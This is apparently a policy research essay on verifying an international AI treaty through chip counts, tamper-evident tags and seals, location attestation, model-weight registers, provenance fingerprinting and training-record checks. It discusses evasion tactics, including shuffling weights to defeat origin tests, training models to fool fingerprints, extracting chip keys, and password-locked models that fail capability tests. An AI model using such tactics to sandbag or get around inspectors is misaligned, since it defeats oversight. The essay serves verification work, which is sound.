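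A delay would help B, because five thousand H100s fill only 625 servers weighing about 80 tonnes in total, which a few lorries could carry away. Inspectors who arrived two days later might find only empty racks and heavy power cables. An agreement could require B to let inspectors watch the exits within an hour or two, even if negotiating access to the building takes longer. B could still protect real secrets, for example by covering machinery or letting inspectors look into a room without entering it.

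Challenge inspections work only when inspectors have good leads. Suppose B has 10,000 buildings with the kind of cooling that a cluster of 1,000 chips needs, and twenty of them contain hidden clusters. If A could demand twenty inspections a year and picked buildings at random, it would have about a 4 per cent chance each year of finding at least one cluster. A larger quota would improve the odds, but it would also let A use inspections to spy on ordinary companies.

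Governments may also hesitate to request challenge inspections. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. A request can reveal what a government's intelligence services know, and if inspectors find nothing, the accuser loses credibility and may find its next request harder to make. A treaty could make challenge inspections more routine by letting each side request a set number each year without stating a reason.

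B could also refuse access. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal itself as a violation, so that A would not have to prove what was in the building. A would then have grounds to respond but still would not know how many chips to add to B's count.

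## Marking chips so that a count stays valid

Suppose inspectors counted 10,000 H100s in one of country B's buildings last year and find 10,000 there again this year. They can't tell whether these are the same chips. B may have moved the originals to a hidden site and put smuggled ones in their place. To rule that out, inspectors need a mark that lets them recognise each chip, or at least each server, as one they have already counted.

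A useful mark identifies a single item, resists copying and transfer to another item, and shows whether anyone has tampered with it. If B could copy marks, two chips could share one entry on the list, and if it could move them, it could take the mark off a broken chip and put it on a smuggled one. *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* (Fetter and Garwin, 1989) sets out nine requirements for such marks, which arms control specialists call tags. Several protect the owner. A tag should not reveal secrets, interfere with normal work or help a rival locate weapons in real time, and it should cost no more than a few per cent of the item's price. A server with eight H100s costs about $250,000, so a tag at 2 per cent of the price would cost $5,000.

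Tags also change what inspectors have to prove. Fetter and Garwin's *Tags* (1990) explained that tagging turns a limit on numbers into a ban on untagged items. The CFE negotiators were then considering limits on more than 140,000 items in 21 countries. No inspection team could count so many at once, but a single untagged tank found anywhere would be evidence of a violation.

### Tags and seals

In the 1980s, Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, began developing the reflective-particle tag for missiles. A technician mixes flakes of hematite, a shiny iron mineral, into a clear adhesive and spreads it on the item, where the flakes set at random positions and angles. A reading device lights the tag from four directions and takes a picture each time, because the pattern of reflections changes with the direction of the light. An inspector later takes the same four pictures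 and compares them with the originals. To copy the tag, a forger would have to reproduce the angles of thousands of flakes.

According to Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues, in *Development of a Non-contact Reader System for Reflective Particle Tags*, the tag has resisted copying and undetected removal, and it tolerates rough handling and years of use. They work at Sandia, though, and another US laboratory defeated the first version in about 1988. Fuller's *US START TID Development Program* (2006) reports that the government then spent $30 million over six years, usually paying one laboratory to develop a tag and a second to attack it. Two methods survived: an improved particle tag, and an ultrasonic scan of features in the missile's own casing.

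START I used neither, relying instead on serial numbers that each owner supplied and applied to its own missiles. Fuller, who managed part of the programme, thinks one or both governments may have found the advanced tags too complicated or intrusive, or that American politics decided the matter. Negotiators for an AI agreement could also have to choose between a mark that is hard to forge and one that both sides will accept.

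A particle tag on the outside of a server would identify the case but not the chips in it. Inspectors could tag the circuit boards that carry the chips, but they would have to open the server to read the tags. A seal on the case is more practical because it shows whether anyone has opened the server since the count. The International Atomic Energy Agency checked more than 17,000 simple seals of this kind in 2021, according to its *small device big effect*. B's 200,000 declared chips would fill 25,000 servers, so sealing them would be a large but not unprecedented job.

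Technicians would have to break some seals to make repairs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, B would replace about 900 of its declared chips a year. Technicians would break more seals than that, because fans and drives also fail and owners upgrade their machines.

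### The buddy tag

Governments are reluctant to let a rival attach anything to a nuclear weapon. Sandia therefore proposed the buddy tag, a token that the owner keeps near each declared item without attaching it. Each side receives exactly one token per declared item. When inspectors name a site, all traffic in and out stops, and the owner switches on the tokens. Motion sensors inside them record whether anyone moves them before the inspectors arrive. The inspectors then count the tokens and the items, and if there are more items than tokens, the owner has more items than it declared.

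Suppose B has 37,500 servers but declares 25,000 and receives 25,000 tokens. If it spreads the extra servers evenly among its declared sites, a third of the servers at each site will have no token. B can't bring tokens from another site in time, because the sensors would register the journey.

In 2017, Sandia and Princeton University built a prototype of the token, described in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (DeLand, Glaser and colleagues, 2017). It used a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, and ran for more than 24 hours on batteries. A green light meant the token had stayed still for the required time, and a red light meant someone had moved it. The design had to detect a move of more than one metre and ignore anything under 75 centimetres, limits the team called somewhat arbitrary. The motion sensor and the metal case each cost several thousand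 dollars. The team said it needed more tests to establish how often the token missed a movement or gave a false alarm.

Alexander Glaser of Princeton and Moritz Kütt, a researcher in Hamburg, later built a version with five cheap accelerometers for $200. Their paper, *Verifying Deep Reductions in the Nuclear Arsenals*, covers indoor and outdoor tests. In one, they put the token beside the tracks of a commuter train whose two cars weigh about as much as a mobile missile launcher. The vibration of a passing train did not set off the token, but it could still detect someone pushing it gently at the same moment, according to Princeton University's *Princeton's small commuter line* (2020). The article gives no error rates, and the token's designers ran these trials themselves, without outsiders trying to defeat it.

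At $200, a token would cost less than 0.1 per cent of the price of an eight-chip server. Tokens would also suit military sites because, as DeLand and colleagues suggest, inspectors could use them to check a limit even if the owner never declared how its items were distributed. Their main weakness is that a token doesn't identify the item beside it, so B could put a dummy server next to each token and move the real one elsewhere. DeLand and colleagues acknowledge this problem for warheads and suggest adding seals or testing a random sample.

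### Serial numbers and secret keys

Prosecutors in the Supermicro case say that the defendants had shipped the real servers to China and set out non-working replicas for inspectors, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers on them. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that equipment works and look for signs that someone has replaced the labels. They also suggest screening by serial number first, then confirming some of the results with a code that only the genuine chip can produce.

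Recent AI chips can produce such a code because each contains its own secret key, a long random number that never leaves the chip. The manufacturer keeps a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signature but not to forge it. An inspector sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs it:

signature = sign(secret key, random number)

The inspector then uses the public key to confirm that the signature matches both the chip and the random number. Because the number is different every time, B can't reuse an old reply. The signed reply is a form of attestation, a message in which a chip reports its identity, location or software.

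A valid reply shows that a device with the right key is switched on and can receive messages, but not that it is the device in front of the inspector, since a server could pass the question over a network to a chip in another city. Inspectors could prevent this by disconnecting the server from the network first.

They also need a list of public keys that they trust. The United States might rely on Nvidia's list for Nvidia chips in China, but Huawei would supply the list for its own processors. If Huawei left 100,000 chips off its list, signatures from the listed chips would not reveal the omission. China could have the same doubts about an American manufacturer. Each side would need to compare the other's list with factory records, such as the number of wafers made.

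### Timing a chip's reply

A verifier can also estimate a chip's location by timing its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go to the chip and back:

greatest possible distance = 300 km per millisecond × reply time ÷ 2

If a trusted server in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, so it cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the limit is 3,000 kilometres. The chip could then be in southern China or in the next building on a slow connection, so a slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away. The chip is usually much closer than the limit because signals travel about a third more slowly in optical fibre than in empty space, cables rarely run straight, and network equipment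 adds delays.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to estimate a chip's position by combining delays from several servers. If the chip is in country B, country A could put one of the servers in its embassy there to make it harder for B to interfere. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run a network of servers.

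Export officials mostly want to know which country a chip is in, but a baseline lists chips by building, and timing is too coarse for that. An unexplained delay of a tenth of a millisecond corresponds to 15 kilometres, so B could move chips across a city without obviously changing the results. The method also works only on chips that are switched on and connected, so it can't track them in a lorry or a warehouse.

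An owner can make a chip's location less certain by slowing its replies. Verifiers can narrow the estimate by assuming that signals travel at ordinary internet speeds rather than at the speed of light, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner with unusually fast lines could then make a chip seem to be somewhere it isn't. They still rate the method as highly effective for enforcing export controls, partly because evading it would take smugglers time and money. A government that wants to hide 100,000 chips could afford to spend far more than a smuggler.

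Avellar and Grunewald also propose a low-technology check in which officials choose serial numbers at random and ask the owner to send those chips to an embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Under a treaty, this check would let A test whether B's listed chips exist without entering a data centre. A would need to request about as many chips as inspectors would have to check on site. B would have to trust A with the hardware for a few days, and embassy staff would need to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers.

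### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Developers have built a rudimentary timing system for the H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. In December 2025, Nvidia was preparing an optional software update that would use reply times to estimate a chip's location. An Nvidia official said it would be about as accurate as other internet-based location services, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. The official gave no figure in kilometres and no error rate.

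Nvidia now offers a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which appears to have grown out of that software. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use the tool so that the US Commerce Department could audit which chips they had and where. It also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 processors. That is a small share of Nvidia's total, since it had shipped 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply.

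The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to *Chip Security Act*, a page on the legislation tracker WTFVote. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that several sources expected the Senate to add it to the annual defence bill. In November, t3n's *Kann Nvidia KI-Chips orten?* (2026) still described it as a bill. On the day of Nvidia's announcement, the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was still urging Congress to put technology restrictions in the defence bill, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. By early December, there was no sign that the Act had become law.

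Even if Congress passes it, the Act may not put location software on every exported chip. A July 2025 version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would also have accepted periodic inventories at the buyer's site or certificates from an American company in control of the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is campaigning for the bill, writes in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly does not require a "kill switch". Because the Act covers exports, it would not mark the chips that American companies keep at home or those that Huawei makes, and a baseline for the United States and China would need to include both.

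### Chips that companies already own

New chips are easier to mark because the manufacturer can build in a key, test it and record the chip before delivery. For chips already in use, verifiers have to rely on whatever security features the manufacturer included. Nvidia planned to offer its location software first on Blackwell chips, which have more attestation features than the older Hopper and Ampere generations. In December 2025, it was still studying what it could do for those older chips. Much of China's legal stock consists of H20s, which are Hopper chips.

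A chip's firmware, the software that controls it at the lowest level, may also be too easy to change. If B could install an update for an inspection and then restore the old version, the update would be of little use. The H100 has some protection against this, but Scher and Thiergart think it is probably not secure enough for a treaty, so a treaty might need new chips.

Owners may refuse to install an update. Chinese companies have a reason to distrust one from Nvidia, because China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned the company about whether its chips contain backdoors. Nvidia denies that they do. An agreement could require both governments to make their companies install an update, but each government would first want to examine the software.

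The most serious problem is physical access. Chipmakers designed these protections to keep commercial customers' data safe from hackers and cloud operators, not to withstand a government that holds the chip, has skilled engineers and can work on it for months. Tee and Happel (2026) note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that such an attacker might be able to extract a chip's secret key. Another device could then answer in the chip's place while the real chip worked elsewhere.

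Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences. Their program makes different parts of a chip race to add one to a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip. The verifier sends a new random number that changes the conditions of the race, so the owner can't reuse an old result. Tee and Happel ran the program ten times on each of 24 H200s for each of two random numbers. They used eight of every ten runs as a reference and tried to match the other two. One run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and the better match of two runs identified it every time.

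The program needs no special hardware, so inspectors could record the fingerprints of existing chips during their first count. But 24 chips is a very small sample. If the single-run error rate stayed at 1.2 per cent, inspectors would misidentify 2,400 of B's 200,000 chips, and the rate would probably rise because more chips would resemble each other. Tee and Happel have yet to show that nobody can imitate a fingerprint, or that it stays the same as a chip ages, heats up or moves to another building.

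Combining the fingerprint with a location check would be harder still, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. If that time varied by 1 per cent, or 29 milliseconds, the uncertainty in the chip's maximum distance would be 4,350 kilometres. Inspectors standing beside the server could still use the fingerprint.

### Adding a sealed processor

Another option is to leave the old chip's firmware alone and add a second, more secure processor to the server. Inspectors would check the AI chips, seal the processor in a tamper-evident case with them, and record the processor's public key. The processor would sign messages and answer location checks. If someone opened the case, the processor could erase its signing key, and inspectors would see the damage on their next visit.

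Researchers have proposed a more ambitious version called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, in which a secure processor could also enforce rules on how the AI chip is used. Scher and Thiergart think developers could add location checks in less than a year once a FlexHEG exists. That estimate excludes the time to develop the FlexHEG and fit it to old servers. It is unclear how close anyone is to having one ready for a treaty.

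Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that location checks using only reply times would take two to four years to develop, which means late 2026 at the earliest. Nvidia's software was in commercial use by then, so that part of the forecast has held up well. But a tool that customers install for their own supplier has to meet a much lower standard than one that A could trust on B's chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggested in August 2026 that a location system for export controls would take about another year.

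Equipping B's 25,000 declared servers would take about 52 days if twenty teams worked eight hours a day and spent twenty minutes fitting and sealing each processor. The United States used the same number of teams for the INF baseline inspections, which had to finish within sixty days. However, a processor that fits one server design may not fit another, or may interfere with its cooling.

The result would be only as reliable as the case and the first inspection. Three experts whom Sandia asked to review the buddy tag, including the lead engineer of the original concept, concluded that it depended completely on its identifier and its protection against tampering. The same is true of an added processor. If B could remove the AI chips without disturbing the case, the processor would keep sending valid messages from a server that no longer contained them.

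### What marks add to a first count

Once inspectors have marked the declared chips, B can't show the same chip at two sites or replace a counted chip with a smuggled one without risking discovery. Marks would also help with the 500 unlisted chips in a warehouse that B blamed on a bankrupt company. If the agreement gave owners six months to present their chips and then banned unmarked ones, inspectors would no longer have to establish when B had acquired the 500, because having them would itself be a violation.

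This works only if nearly all chips need a mark. The MIRI draft exempts sets of up to 16 H100s, so an unmarked chip could be legal under its rules. Inspectors would also need a clear definition of an AI chip, or owners could claim that an unmarked processor was an ordinary graphics card.

Manufacturers' records could make the marks more useful. With sales figures alone, inspectors could learn that about 100,000 of B's chips were missing, but not which ones. If the manufacturer also recorded the serial number of every chip it delivered, inspectors could list the missing ones. If one of those chips was later sent in for repair or found in a police raid, they could trace the buyer, unless it was a front company, and look for the rest of the shipment.

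Every kind of mark requires someone to have access to the chip at least once. Inspectors can't seal a server they have never seen, and a chip that B keeps off the internet won't respond to a signal from an embassy. DeLand and colleagues point out that a country hiding weapons from a tagging system would have to store and maintain them separately, which costs money and increases the chance of discovery. For chips, this would mean a separate data centre with its own technicians and spare parts. Unless someone found such a site, the marks on B's 200,000 declared chips would look the same whether B had hidden another 100,000 or none.

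## What can be recorded about existing model weights

A mark on a chip is useful because the chip can be in only one place, whereas model weights can be in many places at once. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published for download in 2025, fills about one terabyte at 8 bits per weight, and a 10-gigabit connection can make an identical copy in 14 minutes. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft wouldn't change country B's count of its files as it would change its count of chips.

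Even an honest owner would struggle to count the copies of a model. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of chip memory, so two servers can hold one working copy of a terabyte model. B's building with 1,250 servers could hold 625 copies at once, and the number would change whenever operators gave some servers another task. Weights that a developer has published also can't be taken back. Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and the weights of many of them were public.

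A baseline for weights could list which models exist, list where every copy is, or describe what each model can do. Inspectors could check much of a list of models. They could also test what the models can do, but the results would be less conclusive. A list of every copy is realistic only for a model that has never left a closely guarded building.

### What a register of models would contain

Suppose B agrees to register every model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and declares four such models. The threshold keeps the register short, but negotiators would need a rule for variants, since a developer may keep dozens of slightly different versions of one model.

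For each model, B's technicians would save the final weights in an agreed file format, and inspectors would watch a computer calculate the hash. The weights would stay in the building. The format must be agreed because splitting the same weights into 50 files instead of 60 would produce different hashes. B would then declare the model's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers. Inspectors could check this against the file size, which should match the number of weights the architecture implies.

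The next entry is training compute, which inspectors can check with a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights used for each piece of text × pieces of text in training

DeepSeek-V3, another published Chinese model, has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues list. Both compute figures depend on what DeepSeek disclosed, so inspectors would also want the training cluster's records.

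The register also needs a date. By handing over a hash, B can later prove that the file existed by that day, though not when it trained the model. This matters if the agreement bans new large models, because anyone who trains one secretly will want to pass it off as an old one. After the register closed, inspectors could treat any large model missing from it as new, much as they could treat an unmarked chip as illegal. B could keep sensitive entries sealed, as in the escrow scheme for lists of sites, but would have to commit to them before the closing date.

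Finally, inspectors would run agreed tests on the file whose hash they had recorded. Scher and Thiergart suggest running them in a protected area of the chip that runs only code both sides have approved, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. However, a well-resourced state might be able to break that protection.

A model may be able to do more than its test scores show. Users may get better results with clearer instructions, search tools or a little further training. B could also train a model to fail tests on certain subjects unless the user enters a password. Inspectors should therefore treat the recorded scores as minimums and repeat the tests as people find better ways of using the same weights.

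None of these entries would reveal a fifth model. Inspectors could try to rule one out by accounting for all the work B's chips have done, but the margin of error would be far too large. At 40 per cent of their peak 8-bit speed, B's 200,000 declared chips perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. Even if inspectors accounted for 99 per cent of that, the remaining 1 per cent would be enough to train 50 models at 10²⁴ FLOP each.

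A more immediate weakness is that the hash stops matching after even a trivial change to the file. B can rearrange most of the file without changing the model's answers, because each layer contains thousands of hidden units, small calculations that feed into the next step, and their order is arbitrary. B only has to shuffle the units and rearrange their connections to match. To recognise an altered copy, inspectors need a test that compares the models themselves.

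### Testing whether one model comes from another

Training a model from scratch starts with random weights, and traces of them remain in the finished model. If two developers train the same design on the same data from different random weights, the two models' hidden units end up in unrelated orders. If one developer starts from the other's finished weights, unit 57 in the new model will usually resemble unit 57 in the old one.

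Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. For each layer, they pair every unit in one model with the most similar available unit in the other, and then compare the positions of the two:

r = 1 − 6 × (sum of all d²) ÷ (h × (h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units in the layer, and d is the difference between a unit's position and its partner's. If every unit pairs with the one in the same position, r is 1, and for unrelated models it is close to 0. The test uses r and h to calculate how likely unrelated models would be to match this well by chance, and then combines the results for all the layers.

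Researchers tested whether 21 models of the same design, each with about 7 billion weights, were related to one another. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all of them. One model, Llemma, was descended from Meta's Llama 2 and had received further training equal to more than a third of Llama 2's own. In a separate comparison of larger models, the test also linked Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2. Inspectors would face a similar question if a file of unknown origin turned up in B.

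Shuffling the units defeats this test, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second one. Each hidden unit in these models produces two intermediate values, and any shuffle that leaves the model working should move both in the same way. The second test matches one model's units to the other's by the first value, then by the second, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It also identified all 69 related pairs of models, and its results for the 141 unrelated pairs looked like chance. It still worked after the researchers retrained any one of a model's 32 blocks of hidden units from scratch. Unlike the first test, it has no mathematical guarantee on its false alarm rate.

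Neither test can show whether one model was derived from the other or both were derived from a common ancestor. If B's unregistered model matches a registered one, B could say that both came from the same published model, which might be legal.

In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) fed the same 200 texts into each model. They measured how strongly each layer changed the model's internal representation of the text, how that strength differed from the previous layer's, and how far the representation had moved in total. Shuffling doesn't affect these measurements. The researchers compared 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs drawn from 56 models. They also ran five older methods on the same models, though one could not handle compressed versions.

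| What the method compares | Related pairs identified | Unrelated pairs correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (two older methods) | 92% and 94% | 100% for both |
| Internal representations (three older methods) | 100% for all three | 0%, 2% and 29% |
| Changes from layer to layer (Tang and colleagues) | 100% | 100% |

The older methods that compare weights missed some models after developers had trained them much further or reduced their size. The methods that compare representations can wrongly match unrelated models, because models trained on similar text come to represent it in similar ways. Under a treaty, such false matches would lead to accusations against innocent developers. One of these methods wrongly matched every unrelated pair at the cut-off that Tang and colleagues applied to every method.

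The perfect score is encouraging, but the models tested, from seven families, had only 1.7 to 14 billion weights, far fewer than Kimi K2 has. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that they need to study other designs and stronger attacks. Storage would not be a problem. A fingerprint of Kimi K2 takes up about 0.14 megabytes, so a register of 100 that size would fit in an email attachment.

Tang and colleagues tried to defeat their own method by training two models to look different from their originals. Measured similarity fell almost to the lowest possible value on the attacker's texts, but it stayed above the cut-off on the owner's private texts, even though the attacker knew everything else about the method. The test therefore depends on keeping the 200 private texts secret. That would be difficult under a treaty because inspectors would have to run them through B's model in B's building.

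Inspectors would not need to record fingerprints in advance if B kept a sealed copy of each registered file. If a suspicious model turned up later, inspectors would check the sealed copy against its hash, then run both models on texts chosen that day. B would learn the texts too late to train against them.

Comparing a suspicious model with a whole register also risks a false match. According to *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), some existing methods choose the most similar of several candidates. Such a method would name a registered model even if the true parent were missing from the register. The paper instead proposes identifying a set of possible sources with a statistical guarantee.

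### Checking how B trained a model

An origin test can link two models, but it can't confirm B's account of how it trained the first one. Shavit's 2023 scheme for monitoring training runs relied on snapshots of the weights and records of the steps between them. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), by Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud, developed this into a "proof of training data".

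The developer hands over the training data in the order it was used, the settings, the source of the random numbers, and a series of snapshots. Inspectors choose a snapshot, repeat the training steps that followed it, and check that the result is very close to the next snapshot. They can also test the developer's claims about which data it used, because a model temporarily fits the data it was just trained on. If the developer says it used a certain batch between snapshots 499 and 500, snapshot 500 should predict that batch noticeably better than snapshot 499 does. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud found that their checks caught a wide range of forgeries, but they worked with models much smaller than today's largest.

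Suppose B's record has 1,000 segments and 100 of them are false. Inspectors would have about a 35 per cent chance of missing every false segment if they repeated ten segments, and about a 4 per cent chance if they repeated thirty. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, repeating thirty segments would take 16 H100s about 66 days at half their peak 8-bit speed. Storing 1,000 snapshots of a trillion-weight model would take at least 1,000 terabytes.

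Governments don't yet have a version of this they could rely on. Scher and Thiergart call for a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the training data or weights, which they consider "a tall order". Baker and colleagues list another unsolved problem, how to detect code and data designed to pass a partial rerun. Nobody seems to have publicly demonstrated the method on a model of the largest size.

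For models that already exist, the main problem is missing records. A developer that deleted its snapshots in 2024 can recreate them only by repeating the whole training run, and even then small numerical differences might lead to different final weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a partial substitute that needs only the ordered training data and answers from the finished model. Models retain recent training examples slightly better than early ones, which leaves a faint trace of the order. The method is to measure how well a model predicts each example and check whether its predictions improve towards the end of the training order. If the developer shuffled the data, an unrelated model should show no such trend.

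The test was tried on more than 40 models derived from the Pythia and OLMo families, with 1 to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong trend arising by chance was at most about one in 100 million. If B submitted a training record with each registered model, inspectors could run the same test to check whether the record matched the model. B would have trouble inventing a false order that produced the right trend, so the test can support the record's correctness. It can't show that the record is complete, because B could leave out part of the data, such as a collection of papers on weapons, and the rest of the list would still show the trend.

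### Checking which model is running

To check whether B follows a rule about how it uses its models, inspectors would need to know that the model answering users is the one they tested. Scher and Thiergart propose comparing the code and weights used during testing with those in use later. The most direct approach is for a protected area of the chip to hash the weights it loads and sign the result, just as a chip attests to its identity. An owner who extracted the chip's secret key could forge this signed hash too.

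Inspectors could instead have B keep a log of questions and answers, and rerun a random sample of them on the registered file. As with a list of chips, about 300 checks would probably be enough to catch B if it had used another model for 1 per cent of its answers. Inspectors would have to allow for innocent differences, because chips may add numbers in a different order, which occasionally changes a word in the answer. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this variation. B would also have to log every answer, because otherwise it could leave out the ones that came from the other model.

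If inspectors can only send questions to a service, as an ordinary customer does, they have to infer the model's origin from its answers. *Stemma* (2026) reports that its method separates related from unrelated models more consistently than earlier methods. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) also tests services from outside, but assumes that the tester generally has full access to the original model. Company lawyers looking for a stolen model would have that access, but A's inspectors would need B to provide it.

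Origin tests are also poor at distinguishing versions of the same model, because they are designed to ignore small changes. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, six models with further training all had a similarity of more than 0.999 to their original, where 1 is identical. If B removed a registered model's safety training and deployed the altered version, the test would still show a match. Only a hash or a comparison of the model's answers with those recorded earlier would be likely to reveal the change.

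### Proving that someone has deleted a model

B could prove that it had erased a particular drive. In 2010, Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described a method for small devices that would in principle also work for drives. Inspectors send enough random data to fill the whole drive, then ask for a code calculated from all of it. If the drive has no hidden capacity and no connection to another computer, it can return the correct code only by storing the random data, which leaves no room for the weights. Inspectors could also watch B shred the drive.

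Neither method shows whether other copies exist. Inspectors who watch B destroy a chip can subtract one from the number B holds, but when they watch B erase a file, they don't know how many copies are left. Other copies may be in a backup, on an engineer's computer or with a foreign customer, and B's own government may not know about all of them. Inspectors therefore can't conclude from a deletion that the model no longer exists. Deletion can still be worth requiring, because it makes honest companies stop using a model and leaves fewer copies for thieves to find.

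Containment is more promising for future models. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping weights inside one data centre with strong security and close monitoring. One option is to limit how much data can leave, which a text service can tolerate because text is compact. A service that produces 10,000 tokens a second sends out only about 40 kilobytes a second, and a thief restricted to that rate would need more than nine months to copy a terabyte. At a service a hundred times larger, the theft would take less than three days, so a busy site would also need other protection. For an existing model, the owner would first have to show that no copy had left before the monitoring began.

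### Accepting the models that already exist

MIRI's draft treaty avoids most of these problems by letting people keep existing models. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using weights that are already public, but feasible to stop them from substantially changing those models. The draft therefore treats any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training and bans post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. A developer can't avoid the cap by claiming to be finishing a model's original training.

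The cap is about 3 per cent of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. It allows many useful changes, such as teaching a model a new language, but also some harmful ones, such as removing a model's trained refusals, which usually takes much less than 10²³ FLOP. The cap applies to each run separately, so inspectors would have to link successive runs on the same model to stop a developer from splitting a large run into several smaller ones. An origin test could show that two versions were related, but not how much training separated them.

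The draft still depends on knowing which models were trained before the treaty took effect. B would break the treaty by secretly training a new model with 10²⁵ FLOP, but not if it had trained the same model a month before the treaty took effect. A register with a closing date would settle this for models that companies declare. It would help less with a file that appears anonymously on the internet, since it may be impossible to show who trained it or when.

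Accepting existing models also assumes that people can safely keep running them. Scher and colleagues write that if someone trains a model that could cause catastrophic harm simply by running, an agreement will have to control running models as well as training them, which they expect to require more invasive measures. Each new generation of published models makes the draft's approach riskier, because the treaty would accept whatever models existed on the day it took effect.

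### Whether a chip count makes hidden weights less important

One response is that A needn't find every hidden file if it knows where the chips are. Weights do nothing until someone runs them, and running them for many people takes a lot of hardware. The following estimate shows how much text a set of chips can produce:

pieces of text per second ≈ number of chips × peak speed × share of the peak achieved ÷ (2 × weights used for each piece)

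Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its weights to produce each token, or piece of text. At 2 per cent of their peak 8-bit speed, a cautious assumption for so few chips, 16 H100s would produce about 10,000 tokens a second, enough for about 300 conversations at once. A million conversations at once would need about 50,000 H100s at the same efficiency. If B wanted to run a hidden model across its economy or use it as a huge automated workforce, A could therefore learn a great deal from a reliable chip count.

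A single copy needs far less. The table shows how many H100s, with 80 GB of memory each, are needed to hold the weights alone for each of four published models. An operator would also need some memory for the conversations.

| Model | Weights | Size at 8 bits each | H100s needed to hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 70 GB | 1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 355 billion | 355 GB | 5 |
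| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 671 GB | 9 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,043 billion | 1,043 GB | 14 |

All four fit on 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft lets an owner keep unregistered. Those chips would take about six years to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 from scratch, but they can run a copy of it immediately. A chip limit therefore does much more to stop B from making a new model in secret than to stop it from using one it has already hidden.

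Three hundred conversations would be very few for a commercial service but ample for a team looking for flaws in another country's software or trying to design a weapon. B could also run hidden weights on its declared chips. Inspectors who only count chips would not notice, so A would need to check what the chips were doing.

Small models weaken the argument further. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 8 GB and runs on a good gaming computer, which no proposed chip register would cover. Such models are much less capable than the largest ones, but they are improving. MIRI's draft assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. If that continued for four years, and developers achieved it by reducing the number of weights and the amount of training text equally, a model of the same ability would need about a ninth as many weights. A terabyte would become roughly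 110 GB, which fits on two H100s. The real trend may be slower or come mostly from better data. It also would not shrink the file that B has already hidden, so B would have to train a new, smaller model.

Distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), makes that easier. Suppose B uses its hidden copy of Kimi K2 to write 10 billion tokens of worked answers, which would take 16 H100s about 12 days. Training a student with 8 billion weights on those answers would take about eight hours on the same chips. It would use about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far below the 10²² FLOP at which the MIRI draft requires approval. The student would probably be weaker than its teacher, especially on subjects the answers didn't cover, but B could run it on hardware that nobody counts.

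B wouldn't need the teacher's weights if it could buy enough answers from a commercial service. Zhu and colleagues' tests wouldn't connect the student to its teacher, because they treat a model trained from its own random initialization as independent even if it learned entirely from another model's outputs. Inspectors who seized the student could record its hash and test its capabilities, but they might never learn that B had hidden a larger model.
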